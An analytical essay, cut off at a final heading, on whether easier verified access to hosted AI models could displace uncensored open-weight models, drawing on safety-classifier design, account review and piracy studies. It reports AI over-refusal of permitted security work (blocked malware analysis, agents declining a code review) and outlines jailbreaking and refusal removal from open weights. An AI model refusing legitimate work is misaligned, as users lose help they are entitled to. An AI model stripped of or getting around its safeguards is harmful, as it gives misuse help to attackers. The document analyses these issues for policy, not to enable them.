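# Making safe access to AI models more convenient than uncensored alternatives

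## Hosted models, open weights and models with refusals removed

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and xAI all train their models to refuse requests they regard as harmful, and the models sometimes refuse lawful and harmless requests as well. People whose requests are refused can instead download a capable model and run it themselves. Thousands of the models on public sites are versions with the refusals removed. These versions became much easier to make, and more popular, within a few months, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan. One proposed response is to make lawful access more convenient, so that fewer people have a reason to switch.

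A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs and monitor use. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually release it with its refusals intact. An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that someone altered after release so that it seldom refuses.

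### Ways of getting help from a capable model

Most people use a hosted model with its default safeguards. A *verified access program* gives some users the same model, or a more specialised one, with looser safeguards once the provider has checked their identity and purpose. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are two of these, both for security work. OpenAI says on its help page that some safeguards and refusals remain after approval, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies to approved users.

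The third way is an ordinary open-weight model on a machine that the user owns or rents. The developer has no account to suspend and no view of the conversation. What remains is whatever refusal behaviour the developer trained into the weights. (Several makers of open-weight models also run their own chat websites. Someone who uses one of those is using a hosted model, whatever the licence on the weights.)

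The fourth is an uncensored model. People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, probably from all of them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular ones and could defeat the safeguards of every one (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'*, 2026). In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 20 altered models and a set of unaltered open-weight models unsafe prompts, such as requests for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the altered models with 80.0%, so "uncensored" and "refusals intact" are both matters of degree.

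A fifth, illicit way is to *jailbreak* a hosted model, which means finding a prompt or series of prompts that gets it to answer what its safeguards should block. Sokhansanj distinguishes this from using uncensored models. A jailbreak takes some skill to write and the provider may soon patch it, whereas altered weights stay altered and anyone can pass them on. The jailbroken model also still runs on the provider's computers, where someone may notice the misuse.

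These categories overlap a little, because where a model runs doesn't determine how readily it refuses, though the two have mostly gone together so far. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that resells access to models, which suggested that people who wanted such a model had to run it themselves. By September 2026, a US startup was offering one built on a recent open-weight model with many of the safeguards removed, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

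*Friction* is what a user gives up or puts up with to get an answer: time, money, privacy, paperwork and blocked requests. Every way of getting help involves some. Users of a hosted model have some requests blocked and give up some privacy. Verification reduces the blocking but adds forms and waiting. Running a model at home requires hardware and an evening of setup, but after that nobody monitors the user.

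### One request on its way through a hosted service

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a server and asks a hosted model which files the program reads, where it sends them and how it survives a restart. This is a *dual-use request*, one that is equally useful to a defender or researcher and to an attacker. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy exempts defensive malware analysis from its prohibitions, and Anthropic's 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 lists malware reverse engineering among the benign uses. If a service refuses or blocks the request even though its provider's own rules allow it, that is an *over-refusal*.

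It can fail in three places.

The first is the model itself, which has learned in training what to decline. Simply answering or refusing works badly for this kind of request, because an answer may be safe in outline but dangerous in its details. OpenAI made that argument when it introduced GPT-5 and began training its models to give "safe completions", which help as far as the safety policy permits. Our analyst might then get a clear account of the program's behaviour but no working copy of its code. The same request can also get different answers depending on the account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model with a second, stricter refusal boundary that rules out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives. OpenAI switches this boundary on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

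A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them or send them to a weaker model. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one flags anything about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risk. A slower reasoning model then places the flagged response in a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk categories. The first classifier will nearly always flag a question about malware, so the second determines whether the system blocks the analyst's answer.

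Anthropic has its classifiers sort security requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It counts reverse engineering malware as benign, and developing, improving or debugging malware as prohibited. To be surer of catching harmful requests, the classifiers also block some low-risk and even benign ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The over-refusals are therefore partly deliberate, which explains why Anthropic lists malware analysis as benign but warns, on the help page for its verification program, that its classifiers may interrupt it.

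The hospital example is invented, but a similar block has happened to a real user. A writer at the security site AppSec Santa (2026) asked Anthropic's coding tool about a worm that targeted the tool itself, including which files the worm searched, how it encoded the stolen data and which servers received it. The tool returned a policy violation notice with links to the usage policy and the verification program. Guardrails can also give users a worse answer instead of a refusal. Varin Khera, co-founder of the security firm SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek in June 2026 that routine terms of defensive work often triggered Fable 5's guardrails, and that an older model then handled the query.

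The third place is account review, which covers conduct over time. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, tighten its blocking, suggest that the user apply for verified access, cut off advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Judging accounts this way makes a professional malware analyst, who asks about malware all day, look more suspicious than someone with a casual interest. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and gives this as the reason for expanding its access programs.

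Classifiers and trained refusals are separate layers, and it matters which one is blocking a request. When OpenAI removed the system-level guardrails on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders, the share of tasks completed in writing proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates a flaw is real) rose from 5% to 90%, by OpenAI's figures, because classifiers had been blocking those requests. On a harder set of requests, which included bypassing authentication and chaining exploits together, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the same change raised completion only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The model itself was refusing those requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to reach 95%. A provider that wants to be more convenient will therefore find it easier to adjust a classifier than to change trained refusals.

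Better engineering at each layer would help the analyst, but the words of a request may not reveal what the asker wants. A criminal who wants to understand a piece of malware he has bought would type the same question. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. Anthropic writes that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates legitimate penetration testing and similar work from the harmful kind. Users can type that context into the prompt, but they can easily lie about it. So a provider that wants to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones has to look outside the text, at the account's history or at evidence of who the person is.

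### Who wants fewer refusals

Professionals with dual-use work, such as the analyst, get the most attention of any group. Many cyber defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). WYSU adds that law enforcement may use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. These professionals tend to have employers and a track record that a provider can check, and they usually want the strongest model they can get, so they should be the most likely to return if lawful access improves.

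A second group is adults who want lawful content that providers restrict, much of it sexual. WYSU reports that several accounts on X said they had used altered models to generate pornography. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found such models built into applications for erotic role-play. If a provider's rules prohibit erotica, reducing over-refusals won't help these users, because blocking erotica is what the rules require. The provider would have to change the rules. Programs that check professional purpose don't suit them either. An identity check would itself be an obstacle for some, who would presumably rather download a model than attach their legal name to what they want to read.

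People with criminal aims make up the third group. WYSU mentions an individual in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a forum user who wanted a model's help with scam calls. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found uncensored models in services that offered malicious code and child sexual abuse material. No lawful service can compete for this demand, however convenient it is. Looser access might still matter to these people, because some will try to pass as professionals.

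The groups describe purposes more than people. The same analyst might want both a malware report and an explicit short story, and a policy that allowed a hosted model to help with the report would not remove the analyst's reason to download an uncensored model for the story.

### What would count as success

*Displacement* is a user's move from one way of getting AI help to another because the first became worse or the second better. Users can move from hosted models to uncensored ones or the other way. The question is how many people would stop using uncensored models, or never start, if a provider made lawful access to its hosted models easier, which of the groups they would come from, and whether less harm would result.

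Evidence that people leave hosted services when safeguards tighten is weak evidence about uncensored models in particular, because those who leave may not need one. The blocked analyst, for example, could switch to an ordinary open-weight model. It comes with no classifier unless the user adds one, and its trained refusals aren't meant to stop it explaining a malware sample, so it will probably answer. The provider would lose both a customer and its view of the work, but the analyst wouldn't have taken up an uncensored model. The users who go on to uncensored models are those whose requests ordinary open-weight models also refuse, and they may be a rather different group.

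Use of uncensored models can also fall without reducing criminal use. In an invented example, a thousand people use these models, of whom 390 are professionals, 600 want adult fiction and ten are criminals. If better lawful access wins back every professional, the number of users falls by 39%, but all ten criminals still use the models. There may still be a benefit, since defenders with a stronger model can fix more flaws, but a count of downloads would not measure it.

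Harm could even rise while use of uncensored models falls. According to a July 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, a model's capability limits how much help it could give, while its guardrails and disposition determine how much of that help it gives. A criminal who drops a middling uncensored model after talking his way into verified access to a better one no longer counts as a user of uncensored models, but he has become more dangerous. How much more depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models, which the International AI Safety Report, as cited by WYSU, put at less than a year. But the better model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch his account and close it. The developer of a model running on his own laptop would never have known he was using it.

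## The case for competing on convenience

Film studios and record labels spent years trying to stop people from downloading pirated copies. Some people in those businesses came to think they would do better to sell something more convenient than piracy. Applied to AI, the same idea gives an argument in four steps:

1. Many people who use uncensored models have lawful aims.
2. They choose between those models and hosted ones partly by friction.
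3. Hosted models are more capable.
4. So if a provider cuts the friction on lawful work, some of these people will come back.

The conclusion is only about "some", so it doesn't take much to make it true. A provider deciding how much effort to put into this would want to know how many, which depends on how strong the premises are.

Evidence that many users have lawful aims is thin, mostly because nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own machine. An alternative is to study the software built on these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build in an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The other 75% aren't necessarily harmless, and these percentages don't measure users, since one malicious tool might have thousands of users and a harmless one might have none. People who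 sell criminal services also have an obvious reason not to publish their code. The figure supports the claim that many users have lawful aims, but probably not a much stronger one.

Complaints from professionals make it easier to believe that friction matters. Some of OpenAI's security partners had trouble with earlier models refusing dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, treats each blocked request as an operating cost and advises security teams to track how often models refuse them. Washington Examiner's *The 'dangerous' AI models are the ones saving us* says that coders are increasingly leaving frontier models for open ones without guardrails, but this is an assertion in an article against limiting open-weight models, not a measurement. Neither Talos nor the Washington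 Examiner article concludes that providers should win these users back. Talos instead wants security teams to depend less on what a provider allows.

Hosted models are more capable than open ones, but only by months. In July 2026, people in the industry widely saw open models as three to six months behind the closed frontier, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), described an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that could build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier.

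Even that may overstate the lead for ordinary users, who may not have access to the best hosted model. Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first. Hardware limits can widen the lead, since someone running a model at home may have to use a much smaller one than the best free download.

### What OpenAI says and what others might infer

OpenAI relies on parts of this argument. When it started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". It also expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become broadly available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first.

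Two months later OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted to make the tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse" and didn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios reported that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. By October the company was stressing urgency. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before advanced offensive capabilities spread.

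These arguments are about fairness and timing. The February and April posts don't claim that wide access will draw anyone away from an uncensored model, and their reasons would hold even if nobody switched. Wide access could still help a water company fix its software sooner, for example. The displacement argument is an inference from what OpenAI does say. If good-faith users face friction and alternatives are on the way, those users will switch to the alternatives unless the friction is reduced. OpenAI may well believe this too, and it has a commercial reason to keep customers, but its stated reasons aren't evidence for the displacement argument.

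In practice, "widely available" has limits. OpenAI at first released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

### A model of the choice

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together, and which of them matter most. Suppose a user can do her work by one of several routes, such as a hosted model or an uncensored one. The value of a route, per task, is

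V = (1 − r)B − rC − F

where r is the share of tasks that the model refuses, B is the value of a completed task, C is the cost of a refusal (wasted time, interrupted work) and F is all friction other than refusals, including price, setup, paperwork and lost privacy. She gets B on the tasks the model completes, loses C on the ones it refuses, and pays F every time. She picks the route with the highest V.

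All the numbers in this table are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Route | r | B | C | F | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default hosted | 0.20 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.70 |
| Uncensored | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 7.00 |
| Verified hosted | 0.03 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 8.08 |

The default hosted model gives her 8 from the four fifths of tasks it completes, minus 0.8 for refusals and 0.5 for other friction. If her only other option is the uncensored model, she switches to it, even though the hosted model does better work on the tasks it completes. A verified access program brings her back. The paperwork subtracts an extra 1.0 per task, but the drop in refusals adds 2.38.

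Refusals weigh so heavily because with each one she loses the completed task (B) and wastes her time (C), 14 units in all. Default hosted access is worth 9.5 − 14r, so she leaves once r exceeds about 18% and the value falls below 7.0. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured a refusal rate of 12.2% across three models on requests from a defensive security competition, and 19.5% for the strictest model. Real refusal rates can therefore be near the point where a user like her might leave, but the comparison can't show more than that because every other number in the example is invented.

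Verification trades one kind of friction for another, as the table assumes. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a working exploit of a published flaw, to check that a fix has worked. With default access, the service flags the request or the model offers safer help, such as a version scanner. With verified access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. In return, users of the most permissive models have to adopt stricter account security. Verification therefore lowers r and raises F.

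A user who cares more about privacy might subtract 3 from the value of each task if a provider can see her work. Verified access is then worth only 5.08 to her, so she stays with the uncensored model at 7.00. Reducing refusals further wouldn't change her choice, because a verified model that never refused her would still be worth only 5.5. The provider would have to offer more privacy, which is hard to combine with looser safeguards. OpenAI warned in its April post that access to its more permissive models may come with limits on arrangements under which it keeps no data.

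The result is also sensitive to the quality gap. If open-weight models improved until a completed task was worth 9.1 instead of 8, the uncensored route would come out slightly ahead of verified access, 8.10 to 8.08. A lead of some months doesn't correspond to a single value of B, because it adds nothing on tasks both models do well and a great deal on tasks only the newer one can do. The people most likely to come back are therefore those with hard problems, since someone who wants a routine script explained has little to gain from the better model.

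Setting r to zero favors the uncensored model. The altered models that Sokhansanj tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* still declined about a fifth of unsafe prompts on average. Lawful work should provoke fewer refusals than prompts chosen to be unsafe, but a refusal rate of just 2.5% would make the uncensored model in the table worth no more than the default hosted one.

A bigger simplification is that F measures all friction per task, when much of it comes once, at the start. Suppose that setting up the uncensored model adds 50 units of friction, verification adds 100, and each route then adds 0.5 per task. Over 100 tasks, this gives the figures in the table. Now suppose the user has only 50 tasks left. If she hasn't set anything up, verified access is worth 7.08 per task, default access 6.70 and the uncensored model 6.50, so she applies for verification. If she has already set up the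 uncensored model, she doesn't face that friction again. The model is then worth 7.50 per task, so she doesn't apply, even though the offer of verified access is the same.

With the uncensored model already on her machine, she can also try the default hosted model first and switch only when it refuses. On these numbers, that is worth 8.20 per task, more than any single route. Her provider would see a satisfied, paying customer, but it wouldn't see the fifth of her work that she moved to the uncensored model after its safeguards flagged it. If many users behave like this, most displacement will be partial and won't show up in counts of lost customers.

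### What happened with piracy

The view that convenience beats enforcement is usually associated with Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve. "Piracy is almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem," he told The Cambridge Student Online, as quoted in VideoGamer's *DRM drives gamers to piracy says Valve*. He gave the example of a pirate who delivers anywhere in the world at any hour, while the legal seller locks the product to a region. He had already said at a games industry summit in 2009 that pirates were "way ahead of us" on service, according to ABC News' *DICE* (2009).

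Newell knew the market well, but he also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Valve's online store, Steam, competed on the kind of service he was recommending. Steam had 35 million players by October 2011, according to Scott's *DRM Effectiveness* (2011). Others in the media business disagreed with the idea. James Gianopulos, co-chairman of Twentieth Century Fox, said in 2003 that the studios couldn't compete with free.

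A dispute between the television network NBC and Apple provided a test. NBC wanted more flexible prices on Apple's iTunes store, the talks failed, and its older programmes came off the store on December 1, 2007. NBC had reportedly supplied about 40% of the video there. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues were already recording daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular index of files for the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Their paper, *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), compares piracy of NBC's programmes in the two weeks before and after the removal with piracy of ABC, CBS and Fox programmes, which stayed on iTunes. Other influences that month, such as the weather or the approach of Christmas, should have affected all four networks.

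Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% more than piracy of other networks' programmes (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%), or about 48,000 extra downloads a day. There are good reasons to think the removal caused the increase. Piracy of the different networks' programmes had moved together until the end of November, and the researchers found no similar rise for NBC in the same weeks of 2008. Within two weeks, Mininova also had whole seasons of old NBC series, such as *Xena: Warrior Princess*, that it had lacked while iTunes sold them.

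NBC had been selling only about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes, so the extra piracy was about twice the size of the lost sales. Danaher and colleagues explain that a customer who has never pirated anything has to learn how BitTorrent works, and perhaps get over some moral discomfort. After that, the next download takes almost no effort, so she downloads more than she used to buy. This is the setup cost in the model above. The evidence for it is weaker than it first appears, because the interval around the 48,000 estimate runs from 13,500 to 77,400, and the lower end is less than the lost sales.

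NBC's return to iTunes nine months later, in September 2008, is more relevant to a provider hoping to win people back. Piracy of NBC's programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks, a change that wasn't statistically significant. If most of the effort of piracy lies in learning how to do it, we would expect a small fall, since people who have already learned have less reason to go back. But the return coincided with the start of the autumn television season, which made the data very noisy, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth. The NBC case is therefore decent evidence that removing a convenient legal option pushes people towards an illegal one, but very little evidence either way on whether restoring it brings them back.

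Spotify, the music streaming service, is a better test of the second question, because it was a new legal option spreading through markets where piracy was already established. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, compared weekly streaming with weekly unpaid downloads in 21 countries from April to December 2013. They allowed for fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same week. On their estimate, every 47 additional streams displaced one unpaid download. (A stream is a single listen, whereas someone can play a downloaded track for years, so the ratio isn't as feeble as it looks.)

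The same study also found, however, that artists who were streamed more in a given week were pirated more, probably because popularity increases both. Aguiar and Waldfogel trust the country totals more, but those totals measure the effect of streaming only if Spotify's growth in each country was unrelated to changes in people's appetite for music. That may not be true, since Spotify wasn't assigned to countries at random. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), still finds that streaming displaces piracy, though it can't separate the effects of individual services.

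Spotify doesn't settle Newell's point about service and price, either. Three quarters of its users paid nothing and listened to advertisements, so for most users the legal option became more convenient and free at the same time. A provider that wanted to copy this would have to cut the price as well as the paperwork. OpenAI has done some of this for people who protect essential services. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for them.

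Streaming displaced paid purchases too, at a rate of one track sale for every 137 streams. Verified access should similarly draw people who already use the default hosted model. In the worked example, a user content with that model would gain as much from verification as one about to leave it. A program could therefore enrol thousands of people without drawing any from uncensored models, and nobody could tell from its enrolment figures.

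### Where the comparison breaks down

iTunes had to charge for the same episodes that people could pirate for free, and it could offer little in return except ease of use and more consistent quality. An AI provider can also offer a better product, as long as its model is better than the free one. In this respect, the piracy studies probably understate what a convenient legal option could achieve for AI.

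An AI user who runs into a refusal also has more alternatives than an NBC viewer had in 2007. iTunes was by far the largest legal source of video downloads then, so a viewer who wanted to keep downloading had few other legal options. The researchers found no increase in sales of NBC's DVD box sets on Amazon, which suggests that viewers considered only the closest substitute. For an AI user, that is usually another company's hosted model, which takes minutes to try. The more people switch to one, the fewer move to uncensored models and could be brought back by better access.

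Other differences are worse for the argument. Apple could put all of NBC's programmes back on sale, so that customers could buy everything they had been pirating. An AI provider can't offer everything an uncensored model does, because some of that is what the provider means to prevent. Studios also want every pirate to become a customer, so a legal store has no reason to check anyone's motives. A provider that loosens safeguards on dual-use work does have reason to check users' motives, so it can't remove all the friction.

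Piracy also has a deterrent that uncensored models mostly lack. It is illegal, and Danaher and colleagues list fear of punishment and moral qualms among the reasons people pay for what they could take. They expected anti-piracy efforts to depend more on those qualms as the software became easier to use. Aguiar and Waldfogel's model of the choice uses the same idea. A listener pirates a song when the non-monetary cost of doing so is below the price, and one who feels no such cost will never pay for a subscription. Downloading an uncensored model feels much less like stealing. Hugging Face and GitHub, where people get these models and the tools to make them, aren't black markets, as WYSU points out, and an analyst with a lawful purpose may feel no guilt about using them.

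The piracy studies have no real counterpart to the privacy concerns people have with AI models. Neither iTunes nor BitTorrent offered much privacy, and few people care strongly who knows what television they watch. What people type into an AI model can be far more sensitive, such as a client's source code or a medical worry. A hosted service that relies on monitoring can't match the privacy of a model on the user's own machine, however convenient the service becomes.

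## The case for models that users run themselves

Some users want control over the model itself, so they wouldn't return to a hosted model even if it never refused them. In the calculation above, they count dependence on a provider as such a large drawback that reducing refusals can't make up for it.

*Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, who developed the Dolphin models, is an early and blunt statement of this view. His most basic argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Many open models at the time were trained to follow instructions using ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals too. Hartford saw no reason why everybody's model should have the values OpenAI had chosen, and wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own. He argued that anyone who wants to build in different values needs to start from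 a model without the old ones. He also objected that refusals obstruct lawful uses, such as erotic role-play and writing novels whose characters do evil things.

A provider could partly do this by changing its rules on fiction and erotica, or by offering a choice of values. But it would still decide what the choices were, which is what Hartford objects to.

Three years later, people who work in or near security made a related case. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, to analyse a break-in after hosted models blocked the work. Soni and Singh's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The AI researcher Andrew Ng drew a similar lesson that month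 in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in his newsletter. Delangue's business depends on open models, so we should expect him to favour them, but that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

Cisco Talos made the case more generally. It distinguishes data sovereignty, which concerns where an organisation's data is stored and how others treat it, from *operational sovereignty*, which concerns who has the final say over what the organisation's AI may do. A security team that gets fewer refusals from a hosted model is more productive, but the provider still has the final say.

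### Keeping confidential data in house

The logs Hugging Face needed to analyse contained the attacker's commands and references to stolen credentials. Because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own infrastructure, this data stayed in-house. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, partly to keep such data private. Privacy also matters outside emergencies. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, lists it, along with lower costs and greater control, among the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models.

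Better hosted access could partly address this. A provider can promise not to keep what customers send, though that is hard to combine with looser safeguards. Anthropic requires data retention in its verification program, although organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

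Arrangements like these deal with stored copies, but the text still has to reach a machine that the provider runs. They can't help users who are unwilling or not allowed to send it out at all. It's hard to say how much of the demand for models that users run themselves comes from this group, since many people who mention privacy might be satisfied with a good contract.

Open weights don't guarantee confidentiality either. Talos points out that buying hardware can take months, and most security teams lack the specialists to run it. A team can rent machines instead, but dedicated ones are often scarce, and shared ones can bring back the data-sharing concerns the team was trying to avoid.

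### A model that nobody can change or withdraw

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer. The order followed a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

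Two weeks later, Fable 5 was still unavailable, as the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, according to IBM. Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes the worry that American defenders could lose tools that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers would keep using.

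A provider can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. The AI Downside, a critical blog, reports in *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) that about a million people paid for Cursor, and that OpenAI proposed to cut it off after 75 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. Providers may also make smaller changes without notice. Talos worries that such updates could subtly alter a model's behaviour and break a security team's workflow.

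Contracts could deal with much of this. A provider could agree to keep old versions running for a fixed period, announce changes to its safeguards and give long notice before any withdrawal. But such a contract doesn't bind a government. This matters most to customers outside the United States, because the June order was aimed at them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions may encourage other countries to rely more on open-weight models.

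For many customers the practical loss was probably smaller than this suggests. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a blocked user could switch to one of those or to a competitor's before considering a download. A downloaded model will work next year exactly as it does today, but by then newer models may be much better, and its developer has no duty to release a successor. Meta recently shelved plans to open its latest models, according to eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*.

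A downloaded model is still a sensible backup. Talos suggests using hosted models for most work, with software that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a smaller model that the organisation controls. This is the mixed strategy that scored highest in the worked example. A team that adopts it gets both convenience and control, and its provider loses only the requests it was already refusing.

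### Who decides what counts as legitimate

Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his company investigate "without asking anyone's permission". He said that during an incident, defenders can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. The concern about flagged accounts is justified. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of developer documentation, a whole organisation may temporarily lose access to the company's cyber models after suspicious activity if it hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. A customer who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

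In a follow-up letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes asking two hosted coding agents to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source project he and a colleague had released. Anthropic's agent tried to switch to a less capable model. OpenAI's mapped out possible attacks and then declined to go further. His team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

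Ng wanted a review of his own code, which is among the most benign kinds of security work, and a hosted model that did the review would have solved his problem. Delangue, by contrast, objects to needing permission at all. A provider can make permission quicker, easier and more predictable to get, but it can't remove the need for permission without dropping the check.

A wider complaint is that verified access turns AI companies into gatekeepers of the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* explains that competitive advantage in that industry used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos Preview. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published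 criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. Panelists at an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* broadly agreed that these decisions shouldn't rest on AI companies' internal deliberations alone.

The complaint is strongest for firms that sell security services. Under Anthropic's terms as of October 2026, approval covers a firm's own systems, and the firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. It also sells a competing product, Claude Security, which scans customers' code with Mythos 5. Claude Security's customers receive findings and suggested patches, but they don't get direct access to the model either. None of this shows that Anthropic has treated a rival unfairly,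 but a firm has reason to want its own model if its product depends on a competitor's approval.

OpenAI replies that the criteria should be clear and objective, and that identity checks and automated decisions should replace case-by-case judgment. It has also argued against restricting defensive AI to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. OpenAI has not always avoided such restrictions itself, since the first release of GPT-6 Cyber was limited.

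Anthropic's answer distinguishes between using a model and benefiting from it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company writes that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because malicious ones can then try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm with it. Anthropic therefore wants to put Mythos 5 inside tools that defenders already use, and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. It has also published its entry criteria, lets individuals apply for the lowest tier, and allows rejected applicants to try again after seven days.

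These replies answer RUSI's question about criteria fairly well and partly answer its question about recourse, but they don't change who sets the tiers. Meeting a published criterion doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In principle, an independent body could take over some of these decisions. That would address the complaint about companies making them, but not Delangue's objection to asking permission.

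### Responsibility for use

Hartford ended his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. Ng, whose example is a hammer, writes that a manufacturer can do only so much to make one safe, and that whether it helps or harms depends more on the person holding it. He wants less effort to go into making models "safe" and more into making sure people use them responsibly.

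Cars are a poor example for Hartford's purposes, because drivers need licences, vehicles carry number plates and manufacturers have to meet safety standards. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had GPT-4 attack his essay and then defend it. The defence again used driving, as something society handles with rules and accountability instead of a general ban. Society does handle driving that way, but those rules are closer to verified access than to an anonymous download.

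A hosted service could accept much of the argument about responsibility by answering nearly every lawful request, keeping records, and banning or reporting people who cause harm. The argument fits a hosted service better than a private one, because holding users responsible requires knowing what they did, and a model on a laptop leaves no record with anyone else. The argument is therefore a reason for hosted models to refuse less, but only a weak reason for people to run their own.

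The argument also has less force where the harm is severe, because punishing someone afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Ng himself thinks models should refuse requests for detailed directions to harm people or for help with clearly criminal acts.

### Weights that nobody can recall

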